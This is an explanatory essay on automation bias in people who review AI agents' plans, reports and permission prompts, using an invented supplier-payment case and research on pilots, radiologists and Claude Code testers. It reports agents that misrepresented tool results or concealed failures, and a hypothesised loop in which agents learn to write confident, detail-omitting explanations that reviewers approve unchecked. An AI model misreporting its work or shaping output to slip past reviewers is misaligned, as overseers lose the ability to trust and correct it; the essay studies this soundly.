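# Checking what AI agents report at critical decision points, and the problem of automation bias

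## Agents, their reports and the points where a person can check them

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a payment service. Agent information is anything the agent produces that a person may rely on, including findings, plans, requests for permission, accounts of its own actions and the final result. The reviewer is the person who decides whether to accept this information. A checkpoint is a point in the task where work stops, or could stop, until a check is done.

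A checkpoint works only if the reviewer actually checks. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself, can turn the reviewer's decision into a formality. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this bias in fields from aviation to AI-assisted medical diagnosis, and adds that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The bias is now a practical problem for agents because they act as well as advise. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) describes agents that have authority to spend money and that settle payments without a person confirming each one.

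### One batch of invoices, start to finish

Suppose a furniture maker has an agent pay its suppliers, which is an ordinary job. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists agents for capturing invoices, validating them against purchase orders, spotting duplicates, proposing payments and executing them. This week's batch holds fourteen invoices. One, from a sawmill, is for 400 oak panels at €46 each, a total of €18,400, but the warehouse rejected 20 of the panels, so the company owes only €17,480. The mailbox also contains a message from a fraudster posing as the sawmill and announcing a new bank account.

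The agent begins with a plan to match each invoice to its order, look up the bank details and pay everything due by Friday. The clerk who assigned the job relies on this plan to predict what the agent will do. She can compare it with the company's payment policy and its list of open invoices, and she might notice that it leaves out the warehouse's delivery records. She cannot yet compare it with the agent's actions, which people seem to forget easily. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes experienced software developers who treat a coding agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will later do.

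Next the agent looks up where to send the money, finds the message and returns the new account number. No person relies on this finding yet, but every later step of the agent's work depends on it. Someone can check the number independently by calling the sawmill on a telephone number the company already had. Replying to the message would prove nothing, since the fraudster would answer. IC3's *Business Email Compromise* (2024), a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, recommends using a second channel like this to verify any request to change account information. It reports 305,033 incidents of such fraud, in the US and abroad, between October 2013 and December 2023. IC3 puts the losses for 2025 at $3 billion.

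The agent then reports that it matched fourteen invoices and updated one supplier's bank details. The finance manager relies on this summary, but the evidence that could correct it is in the order, the delivery record and the invoice. Accountants call comparing all three a three-way match, and ISCA's *SSA 315* (2021), an auditing standard from Singapore's institute of chartered accountants, gives it as an example of a control that software can perform. The agent compared invoices with orders only, so "matched" is accurate about the order but wrong about the delivery. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a collection of test tasks for agents, includes nearly the same problem in a task where the agent must match six invoices line by line and a delivery record changes to show rejected units just as the agent first reads it.

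The manager could also open the trace, the record of the agent's steps, stated reasons and tool results. The tool results come from outside the agent if other software logs them, but the stated reasons are the agent's own account. The trace is also hard to read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who worked with a verbose display of an agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects.

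The agent then sends a permission prompt, a message asking the finance manager to approve or reject one action, in this case paying the sawmill €18,400 to an account ending 4471. The manager relies on this prompt, but it leaves out the warehouse record and the supplier file, which both contain evidence against the payment. The supplier file still lists the old account number.

She approves, the agent pays, and the payment service returns the word "submitted". The bookkeeper, who sees the invoice marked as paid, and the agent's remaining steps both rely on that word. Only the bank's own record can show whether the money moved, and how many times. In *AGIBenchmark*'s invoice task, too, the first posting returns "submitted", while the true state is in the ledger. An agent might also pay twice. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested 12 model configurations on purchases from simulated sellers,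 and agents paid again in 52 of the 108 encounters where a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought. Paying a supplier invoice twice would be the same mistake, but these were small data purchases, so the figure doesn't carry over directly. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US government's manual on financial controls, suggests the standard defence, which is to use unique invoice numbers so that a system processes each claim only once.

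Finally, the agent reports that it paid all fourteen invoices with no exceptions. The finance manager relies on this report, and later so does whoever closes the month's books, and perhaps an auditor. They can compare it with the bank statement, the delivery records and, in a few weeks, the sawmill's complaint that no money arrived. By then, a check may find the error too late to undo it. IC3 urges victims to ask their bank for a recall immediately.

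A human accounts department would normally split this work among several people. ISCA describes the segregation of duties, under which different people authorise transactions, record them and hold the assets, so that nobody can both make an error and conceal it. The agent in the example finds the account, sends the money and writes the record. *Agent Money Benchmark* raises the same concern about purchases, because a client who delegates one gives the agent control of both the money and the evidence the client will later see. Its scoring therefore starts from the settled charges and compares them with the sellers' quotes, the deliveries and the agent's expense report.

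### Approval, verification and monitoring

When the finance manager clicked "approve", she gave permission without verifying anything. Verification means comparing a claim or a proposed action with evidence from outside the agent's own account. Approval alone does not require that comparison, however senior the approver is.

Auditors use these terms a little more loosely. Under ISCA's definitions, an authorisation affirms that a transaction is valid, and may take the form of a manager's approval or a verification. A verification compares two or more items with each other, or one item with a policy. A manager who compares the agent's summary with the agent's plan has therefore done a verification, but the two will agree if both rest on the fraudster's message, so the check won't reveal the fraud.

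Verification can also happen with no person present. ISCA's example is software that compares the unit price on an invoice with the unit price on the order, approves the invoice for payment if the difference is within a set tolerance, and flags it otherwise. This is a real check against independent evidence, but it covers only what it compares. The software would approve the sawmill's invoice, because the price of €46 is correct and the software doesn't compare quantities or bank accounts.

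In monitoring, the agent keeps working while a person watches and can step in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists approval checkpoints separately from monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight because people cannot approve every action in a long chain. Cost can also rule out individual approval. Srivastava and Paul measured a median agent payment of $0.007 and put the cost of one human review at 143 times that, or about a dollar, so nobody will review such payments one by one. A review could still be worthwhile for a transfer of €18,400.

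Letting work run does not make the checking go away, though. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that it moves: before the task, someone must decide what the agent may do; during it, the system must keep enough evidence for someone to intervene; afterwards, someone must validate the result and repair the damage. (Accountants also use "monitoring" in a second sense. For GAO, reconciling two sets of records is a control, and inspecting whether staff did the reconciliation properly is monitoring. A planted error, meaning a known mistake that someone puts into the work on purpose to see whether the reviewer catches it, belongs to this second kind, since it tests the check and not the payment.)

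### Automation bias and what resembles it

The usual formal definition of automation bias comes from Mosier and colleagues. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes their definition, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. The definition covers two errors, and both could occur with the sawmill's invoice.

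A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. The manager sent €18,400 to account 4471 because the agent proposed it, although the correct number was one click away in the supplier file. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not point it out. The agent did not flag the 20 rejected panels, so the manager never thought about deliveries. She would have overpaid by €920 even with the right bank account. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes both errors among clinicians, who may avoid a suitable medicine because of a mistaken alert, or miss a dangerous prescription because no alert appeared. The paper also notes findings that some people follow wrong advice even after they have looked at the information that could correct it.

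Complacency is too little monitoring. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* lists the elements common to its definitions: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm requires, and a failure follows. If company policy requires the clerk to compare every tenth payment with the bank record, and after three months without finding a discrepancy she compares almost none, that is complacency, regardless of what she would have concluded if she had looked. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Omission errors in particular often fit either label.

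Anchoring is a pull toward the first answer a person sees, whether or not it comes from a machine. Suppose an invoice includes a freight charge of €640, which the agent describes as reasonable. The manager would have guessed €400 unprompted, but after seeing the larger figure she decides that about €600 is fair and approves the charge. She did think about it, but she started from the figure on the invoice instead of making her own estimate first. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, warns that a reviewer who anchors on an agent's framing ends up measuring conformity to the agent rather than whether the claim is valid.

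Justified trust can look exactly like automation bias to an observer. If someone has audited 5,000 of the agent's unit price readings and found no mistakes, a manager who skips that check is relying on evidence from the audit. That evidence justifies trust only in the kind of reading that was audited. If she also accepts changed bank accounts without checking them because the price readings were accurate, she is showing automation bias.

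### Counting good and bad decisions

Telling these apart for one click is often impossible. Over many decisions it is easier to see whether review does any good. Suppose the manager reviews 200 proposed payments, 10 of them wrong (again, invented figures):

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound payments (190)** | 171 | 19 |
| **Wrong payments (10)** | 6 | 4 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous items that a reviewer or an automated check stops. The manager stopped 4 of 10, or 40%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items wrongly stopped, and hers was 19 of 190, or 10%. Both rates are necessary because overall accuracy can be high even when every bad item gets through. The manager decided correctly on 175 of 200 payments, or 87.5%. If she had approved everything without reading it, she would have scored 95% with a catch rate of zero.

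Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, case by case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition based on a person's ability to tell the two apart and act on the difference. Over-reliance accounts for the 6 wrong payments that went through, and under-reliance for the 19 sound ones that did not. By this standard, a person who accepts everything from a very accurate system may get good results without showing appropriate reliance, because she is merely complying.

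*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI advice, shows how the totals can mislead. The advice was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode right advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, so they overrode about 39% of the wrong advice (the catch rate) and about 28% of the right advice (the false alarm rate). Between two of the conditions, the share of right advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. People had become more willing to follow the AI and no better at spotting its mistakes, but correct decisions overall still rose from roughly 62% to 67% because most of the advice was right.

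### Why an agent is harder to check than a single prediction

Experiments like that one, and much of the older research on AI oversight, concern one piece of advice at a time. Mitchell and colleagues contrast checking the correctness of a single output, such as a risk score, with overseeing agents that produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them.

Each added step gives errors another place to enter. If each of 20 steps is right 99% of the time, and the steps fail independently, the whole chain is right only about 82% of the time. An error can also spread to later steps. The false account number entered at the look-up, then passed into the summary, the prompt, the payment and the final report. A reviewer may see their agreement as confirmation, even though the number in all of them came from a single email.

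The output is open-ended as well. A reviewer who reads a summary of fourteen invoices has no reference answer to compare it with and cannot easily see what it leaves out. *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that a concise result can hide when the decisive action occurred. The reviewer also cannot assume that the account is faithful. Mitchell and colleagues cite agents that misrepresented what their tools returned, and others whose reports concealed failures. Asking for approval more often is not an obvious remedy, because frequent routine requests lead people to pay less attention to what they approve, an effect known as approval fatigue.

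Agents' actions also take effect immediately. A doctor can ignore a bad risk score before anything happens to the patient, but if an agent corrects its report after a payment has settled, the correction does not bring the money back. The sign-off can therefore matter a great deal, and *Autonomous Research Agents* observes that an agent's result may look clean at that point while its defect is invisible. The sawmill's prompt is an example. The supplier's name is right, the amount matches the invoice and the account number has the correct number of digits, but the problem is in a warehouse record and an email that the manager has not opened.

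## Why people accept automated advice without checking it

Psychologists began studying lapses like the finance manager's in the 1990s, as computers took over more of the work in airline cockpits. Their experiments, and later ones with doctors, point to several causes, which can act on the same person at once.

### Less search once an answer is there

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Skitka describes the design in detail in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed one button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed another whenever a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told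 them how to respond. The experimenters told these students that the aid sometimes failed but the gauges and map never did.

Out of 100 events, the aid failed to report six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction for six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unreported events, while students who had only the gauges and the map missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six, even though the gauges or the map showed that each one was wrong.

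People who follow an automated aid when other instruments contradict it might have checked the instruments and believed the aid anyway, or they might not have looked. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios that presented both sources. Seventy students imagined themselves as pilots who hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, the gauges show engine 2 failing, and the pilot must shut one down. Each student chose 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Students mostly followed the source with the higher stated reliability. A similar scenario about a car, with 69 other students, gave an average of −0.01.

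Skitka concluded that the errors in the simulator happened because people failed to look. That seems right for most of the errors, though some people in the prescribing research did look first. A questionnaire that prints the contrary evidence on the page, gives a reliability figure and puts no time pressure on people is also an easy test.

Eye tracking gives more direct evidence. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study of mammogram readers. When an AI system wrongly indicated that a mammogram was clear, readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39%. Their eyes also fixated less often on these cases and for less time. An agent's closing line that it paid fourteen invoices "with no exceptions" could have a similar effect, because it gives the reader a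 reason not to check them.

### Attention drawn to other tasks

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey trace complacency to competition for attention between the manual tasks people have to do and the automated task they are supposed to monitor.

Much of this argument rests on an experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993. Participants tracked a target by hand, managed fuel and monitored an automated system that was supposed to correct engine faults. They noticed only 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but 82% when it kept switching between high and low. Participants who had only the engines to watch caught nearly all the failures, so the failures were not hard to see. Those with several tasks had moved their attention to the work that seemed to need it, and a system that performed steadily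 made this easier. Parasuraman and Manzey found the same pattern among experts, and simple practice did not remove it.

People who use agents nearly always have other work to do, since they use agents to free up time, but automation bias can occur without a second task. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants, cites an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera that found the bias in people who had only one task. The earlier review linked the bias more closely to mental load than to having multiple tasks. The harder an output is to verify, the more likely people are to trust it unduly. By that account, a finance manager with a free afternoon might still accept an agent's summary if checking it meant opening forty documents.

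### Belief that the machine knows better

Trust in the system only partly explains why people accept automated advice without checking it. Romeo and Conti count trust among the main factors, together with the complexity of the task. But in a study of 223 dermatologists that they review, trust accounted for at most 24.1% of the variation in how much the doctors relied on AI advice. In another, radiologists relied on advice labelled as coming from an AI even though they rated it lower in quality.

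Skitka's students didn't think highly of their aid either. They estimated that its instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Students who gave lower estimates followed fewer wrong instructions, but a low opinion of the aid evidently wasn't enough to make people check the gauges.

Expertise should help, since experts can compare the machine's advice with their own judgement. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Every image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

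| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got more than half of these images wrong. The drop overstates the harm of bad advice in one respect, because it is measured from the scores in the middle column, which good advice presumably raised above what the radiologists would have managed alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated and was wrong on 12 of 40 images.

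A smaller study found less automation bias among experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which falsely indicated aneurysms. With the false markings, inexperienced readers rated only 23.3% of the affected scans as unremarkable, down from 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable either way. These percentages come from only 30 readings per group, but the conflict between the studies may reflect a real difference. According to Romeo and Conti, experience protected Dratsch's radiologists against suggestions that exaggerated the danger but not against those that understated it. The false markings in the aneurysm study were of the first kind. An expert may find it easier to dismiss a warning about something she can see is harmless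 than to find something the AI has missed.

Knowledge of AI is another possible protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately added errors to the recommendations for three of the six cases.

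Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. Because only half of the second group's cases contained errors, the drop on those cases was probably about twice the average drop. Physicians could choose whether to consult the model, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

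A little knowledge of AI may even increase overreliance on it. In a study of 9,000 people, reviewed by Romeo and Conti, Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew almost nothing about AI tended to avoid its advice, people with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and the most knowledgeable struck the best balance. The trained physicians could belong to the middle group, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

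### Responsibility felt to lie elsewhere

After the flights, Skitka asked the students who had used the aid whether it had let them hand off responsibility for the gauges and waypoints. Those who agreed more strongly missed more of the events the aid failed to report and followed more of its wrong instructions. This is a correlation among 39 people, and because they answered after flying, some may have agreed as a way to explain their mistakes.

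If diffused responsibility is part of the problem, adding a second person might not solve it. In a follow-up experiment, 48 students flew alone and 48 pairs flew together, with both members responsible for monitoring. The pairs made as many errors as the students who flew alone. But the co-pilots had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so divided attention could also explain the result. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one reliably reduced their errors. Students who had the two kinds of error explained to them obeyed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, against 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many silent events.

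The evidence on whether accountability makes people check automated advice is mixed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that students made fewer errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues held professional pilots accountable in simulated flights, it had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but this finding came from a later analysis, and such pilots may simply be more careful. In a 2023 study of hiring decisions that Romeo and Conti review, emphasising participants' responsibility did not make them check more, while warning them that the AI could be wrong did. There is therefore little evidence that a line such as "you are responsible for this payment" under an approve button would make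 people check more.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots often "remembered" instrument readings that would have supported the automation but had never appeared. Similarly, a reviewer who tells an auditor that she checked the supplier file may believe it even if she didn't.

### Rare errors

People miss things more often when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). Their participants looked for tools in pictures of jumbled objects, a rough imitation of airport baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Participants who rarely found anything gave up each search sooner, though the tools were no harder to see.

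Some of these misses may be accidental responses. When Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their previous answer in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), the effect largely disappeared, which suggests that people had pressed "absent" out of habit and noticed a moment too late. Wolfe and colleagues replied the same year with more realistic baggage images, and the effect persisted even when people could correct their answers. Both explanations are plausible for permission prompts. A manager who has clicked "approve" two hundred times may skim the next prompt, or she may read it properly but find that she has already clicked.

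Looking for a tool in a picture is very different from reading an agent's payment summary, so the percentages shouldn't be applied there. The direction of the effect still matters, because a catch rate measured with frequent errors may be too optimistic when errors are rare. About a third of Dratsch's test mammograms came with wrong advice, as did half the cases given to physicians in the flawed group. A reviewer whose agent makes one mistake in five hundred payments gets much less practice at finding mistakes.

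A more reliable system can leave fewer undetected errors in total, even when reviewers miss a larger share of them. With Wolfe's figures, 10,000 items at a 10% error rate contain 1,000 errors, of which people miss 160 (16%). At a 1% error rate, there are 100 errors and people miss 30 (30%). The reviewer then adds less protection, which matters to a company that relies on her to stop the one payment that could ruin it.

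### Skills lost through disuse

The causes described so far can affect people on their first day using a system. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, described one that develops more slowly. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators the rest, which usually includes watching the system and taking over when it fails. To take over, operators need practised skills and a good sense of the plant's current state. They used to get both from running the plant by hand, which they no longer do.

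Watching is a poor substitute for that practice, because people can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where hardly anything happens. And if the designers installed the computer because it decides faster or better than a person, the operator can't check its decisions as they are made, and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant may cope well because they learned the work by hand, but their successors won't have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

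Bainbridge inferred the decline from what psychologists then knew about skill and memory, and did not measure it. Recent medical data fit her argument. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had started using AI to detect polyps. They looked only at examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, with different patients in the two periods and no comparison centres, so something other than lost skill could explain part of the fall. Even so, the detection rate fell within months among doctors who had learned to work without the AI.

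Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to agents. They argue that supervising an agent wears down the abilities it requires, such as critical judgement, knowledge of the field and awareness of the situation. People who no longer gather evidence or weigh alternatives themselves get less practice, and newcomers who start out with an agent may never learn how. They add that experts over-rely on AI too, especially just outside their own specialism, as when an experienced developer has an agent write code in an unfamiliar programming language.

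Their position paper has no experiment of its own, and the evidence it cites supports some of these claims much better than others. There is decent evidence that people who rely on AI take shortcuts, such as treating fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. The claim about lost skill rests mostly on people who use AI to do a task, not on people who supervise an agent doing it. One cited study measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That doesn't show that a finance manager who has approved an agent's payments for a year has become worse at spotting a fraudulent one. It may well be true, but showing it would require testing her at the start and end of the year, and ideally comparing her with a colleague who kept paying invoices by hand.

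Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to use search engines sensibly. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is supposed to authorise while a long plan is still running. This is a fair reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not rule adaptation out. Their further argument, that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up, is a forecast.

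### Careless approvals as training data

Their most worrying idea is that careless approvals can train agents to produce work that people are more likely to approve without checking. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they judge deployed agents partly by how often users complete tasks or reject the agent's proposals. Suppose a tired reviewer approves any payment with a confident explanation. If the developer counts her approvals as successes and trains on them, the next version of the agent will write more confident explanations, and perhaps shorter plans that omit awkward details. These are easier to approve, so she checks even less closely, and her approvals become even weaker evidence of good work.

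This can happen without anyone intending it. According to Mitchell and colleagues, it can occur whenever a developer wants correct actions that someone has properly checked but measures approval instead. In the sawmill case, the manager's click would count as a success in the data on the day of the payment. The supplier's complaint would arrive weeks later and might never be connected to the click.

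Mitchell and colleagues rightly call this a potential feedback loop, since they report no agent that has gone through it. They do have evidence for some parts of it. Users prefer models that flatter them and trust those models more, and users have given favourable ratings to conversations that left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. For the complete loop, the developer would also have to use approvals as a training signal, reviewers would have to become less careful over time, and the training would have to respond to that carelessness more strongly than to the real failures that also show up in the data. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers are moving towards feedback produced by AI. They take this as a reason to doubt that human feedback can keep correcting the models, but it would also weaken the loop, since the approvals of tired reviewers would count for less.

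### When accepting without checking is sensible

If a system is nearly always right, a person who checks everything it produces wastes time that she could use better elsewhere. This is a serious objection to treating unchecked acceptance as a failing, as much of this research does. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that even someone who monitors a system at the ideal rate will miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove that she was complacent.

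A simple calculation shows when the objection succeeds. A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the item is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal this, *L* is the loss it would prevent, and *c* is the cost of checking. Take an invoice for €60 of sandpaper from a regular supplier, with an error chance of one in a thousand and a check that finds nine errors in ten. The check prevents an expected loss of about 5 cents. If it takes a minute or two of the manager's time, she should skip it. Now take the sawmill's €18,400 and its new bank account. If only one such change in a hundred is fraudulent, a phone call that exposes nine frauds in ten is worth about €166, and it costs perhaps €5. (All the probabilities are invented.)

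Skitka's experiment offers the objection some support, because students did better overall with the aid than without it. Those with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12.

But they could also have used the aid and looked at the gauges. That would have taken some attention from the joystick task, so if skipping the gauges was a sensible choice, one would expect them to have tracked better. They did not track significantly better than the unaided students, and they did not find the session any easier. A finer measure might have shown some benefit, but on the available evidence, they were less accurate on those 12 events without gaining anything.

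The radiologists have a better excuse, because the first ten suggestions they saw were all correct and they had no way of knowing that the rest would be worse. But ten cases are not many, since a system that is wrong a quarter of the time would still get ten in a row right about once in 18 attempts. The radiologists also had the images in front of them, and their job is to read those images, so they already had at least some of the evidence they needed.

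Acceptance becomes a bias when a person's checking stops responding to how likely an error is, how much harm it would do, and how easily she could find it. A manager who lets the sandpaper invoice through but telephones the sawmill is still responding to these factors. If she lets both through, she is biased, even in a week when both payments turn out to be correct. She is also biased if she never samples the agent's work, because she can't find out that the agent has got worse and so can't update her estimate of *p*. Fraud makes this more dangerous, since a fraudster who learns which payments go unchecked will aim for those.

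### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore automated advice that would have helped them, and a reviewer who does this routinely can harm a company as much as one who approves everything. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 US physicians diagnosed difficult cases. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. Part of that gap probably comes from the prompts, because the researchers carefully wrote the ones for the model's solo attempts, while the physicians had to write their own. Still, the physicians who had GPT-4 got almost no benefit from it, even though it was better at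 diagnosing these cases.

First impressions can lead people to trust a system too much or too little. In an experiment with 116 participants that Romeo and Conti review, people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it too much and made more errors, while people who saw its weaknesses first underestimated what it could do. Experts were especially sensitive to the order. An accounts department whose new agent gets a payment wrong in its first week may keep rejecting its sound proposals long after the developer has fixed the fault.

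Three of the 35 studies in the review found no automation bias. Their participants accepted advice that agreed with what they already thought and were sceptical of the rest, which is confirmation bias. In one of the three, participants were more likely to end a teacher's contract because of a low algorithmic score if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than if the teacher had a Dutch name and a similar score. Someone with this bias may approve and reject advice in reasonable proportions, so a manager who looked only at her approval rate would see nothing wrong. The review can't be used to estimate how common such people are, because Romeo and Conti selected studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance, and researchers who set out to study over-reliance are more likely to design experiments that can find it.

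## How often people catch an agent's mistakes

Studies using flight simulators and mammograms help explain why people miss a system's mistakes, but they don't measure how often someone supervising an agent at work catches them. Two 2026 experiments come closer to measuring this. Both are from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and involve Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. One measured how often people stop an obviously dangerous command, and the other measured how far an agent can steer experts between equally reasonable choices.

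### One dangerous command in each session

In manual mode, Claude Code shows the user a permission prompt before it runs a command, a line of text that tells a computer to do something, such as install a program or delete a folder. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for most subscribers to auto mode, in which an automated classifier allows or blocks each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change partly with an experiment on how people respond to the prompts.

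Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen had changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

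The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a sampling error of about two points either way. The classifier stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If fast clickers reached 50 prompts more often than careful readers did, that difference accounts for part of the drop.

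Fatigue can't fully explain the low catch rate, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. If Anthropic had kept every session short, the catch rate would presumably have risen only to about 17%, which is still very low for a command that anyone who knew the field should have recognised as dangerous.

### What a person adds to the classifier

Many companies would like to have both checks. Anthropic reports that the classifier stopped 800 commands that the tester had approved, and that testers stopped 6 that the classifier had let through. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

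| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier stopped it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier let it through** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the two checks stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so adding the person raised the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points. Adding the classifier to the person's review raised it by 76 points.

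The low human catch rate explains only part of this. If the two checks had been independent, meaning that a miss by one did not make a miss by the other more or less likely, testers would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the classifier's 116 misses. They caught 6, or about 5%. Among the commands the classifier stopped, they caught nearly 15%. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide.

A likely reason is that both were judging much the same thing. A tester has a fair chance of catching a command that looks alarming, and the classifier will almost certainly catch it. Both can miss a command that is harmful only because of something it doesn't show, such as that a folder holds the only copy of a file. This is a guess, because Anthropic doesn't list the commands. Similarly, a second manager who read the prompt for the sawmill's payment would add much less than a phone call to the sawmill,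 because they would be judging the same information as the first.

In ordinary use, the person might add less than 0.6 points. The testers and the classifier judged the commands separately, but a person working behind a classifier would see only the commands it had let through. Dangerous commands would reach her about a ninth as often, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare. She would also know that the classifier had already checked each command, which could make her less careful. A person who judged only a handful of commands a day, with time to look into each, might do much better than these testers, but the experiment didn't test that.

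The time the extra protection takes depends on how rare dangerous commands are. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds to read (both figures are invented). The person stops one extra dangerous command for every 176 that occur, so she would spend roughly 240 hours reading about 176,000 prompts for each extra one she stops. That could be worthwhile if the command would have wiped a hospital's records, but it would make no sense for a hobby project with a backup.

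### Reasons to doubt the 13.6%

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if the agent had deleted something. Some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Approving a destructive command there is less careless than approving it on a company's live database. Developers who could lose a month of their own work would probably read more closely. The low stakes are harder to connect to the decline within sessions, since they did not change during a session, unless testers gradually concluded that nothing there mattered.

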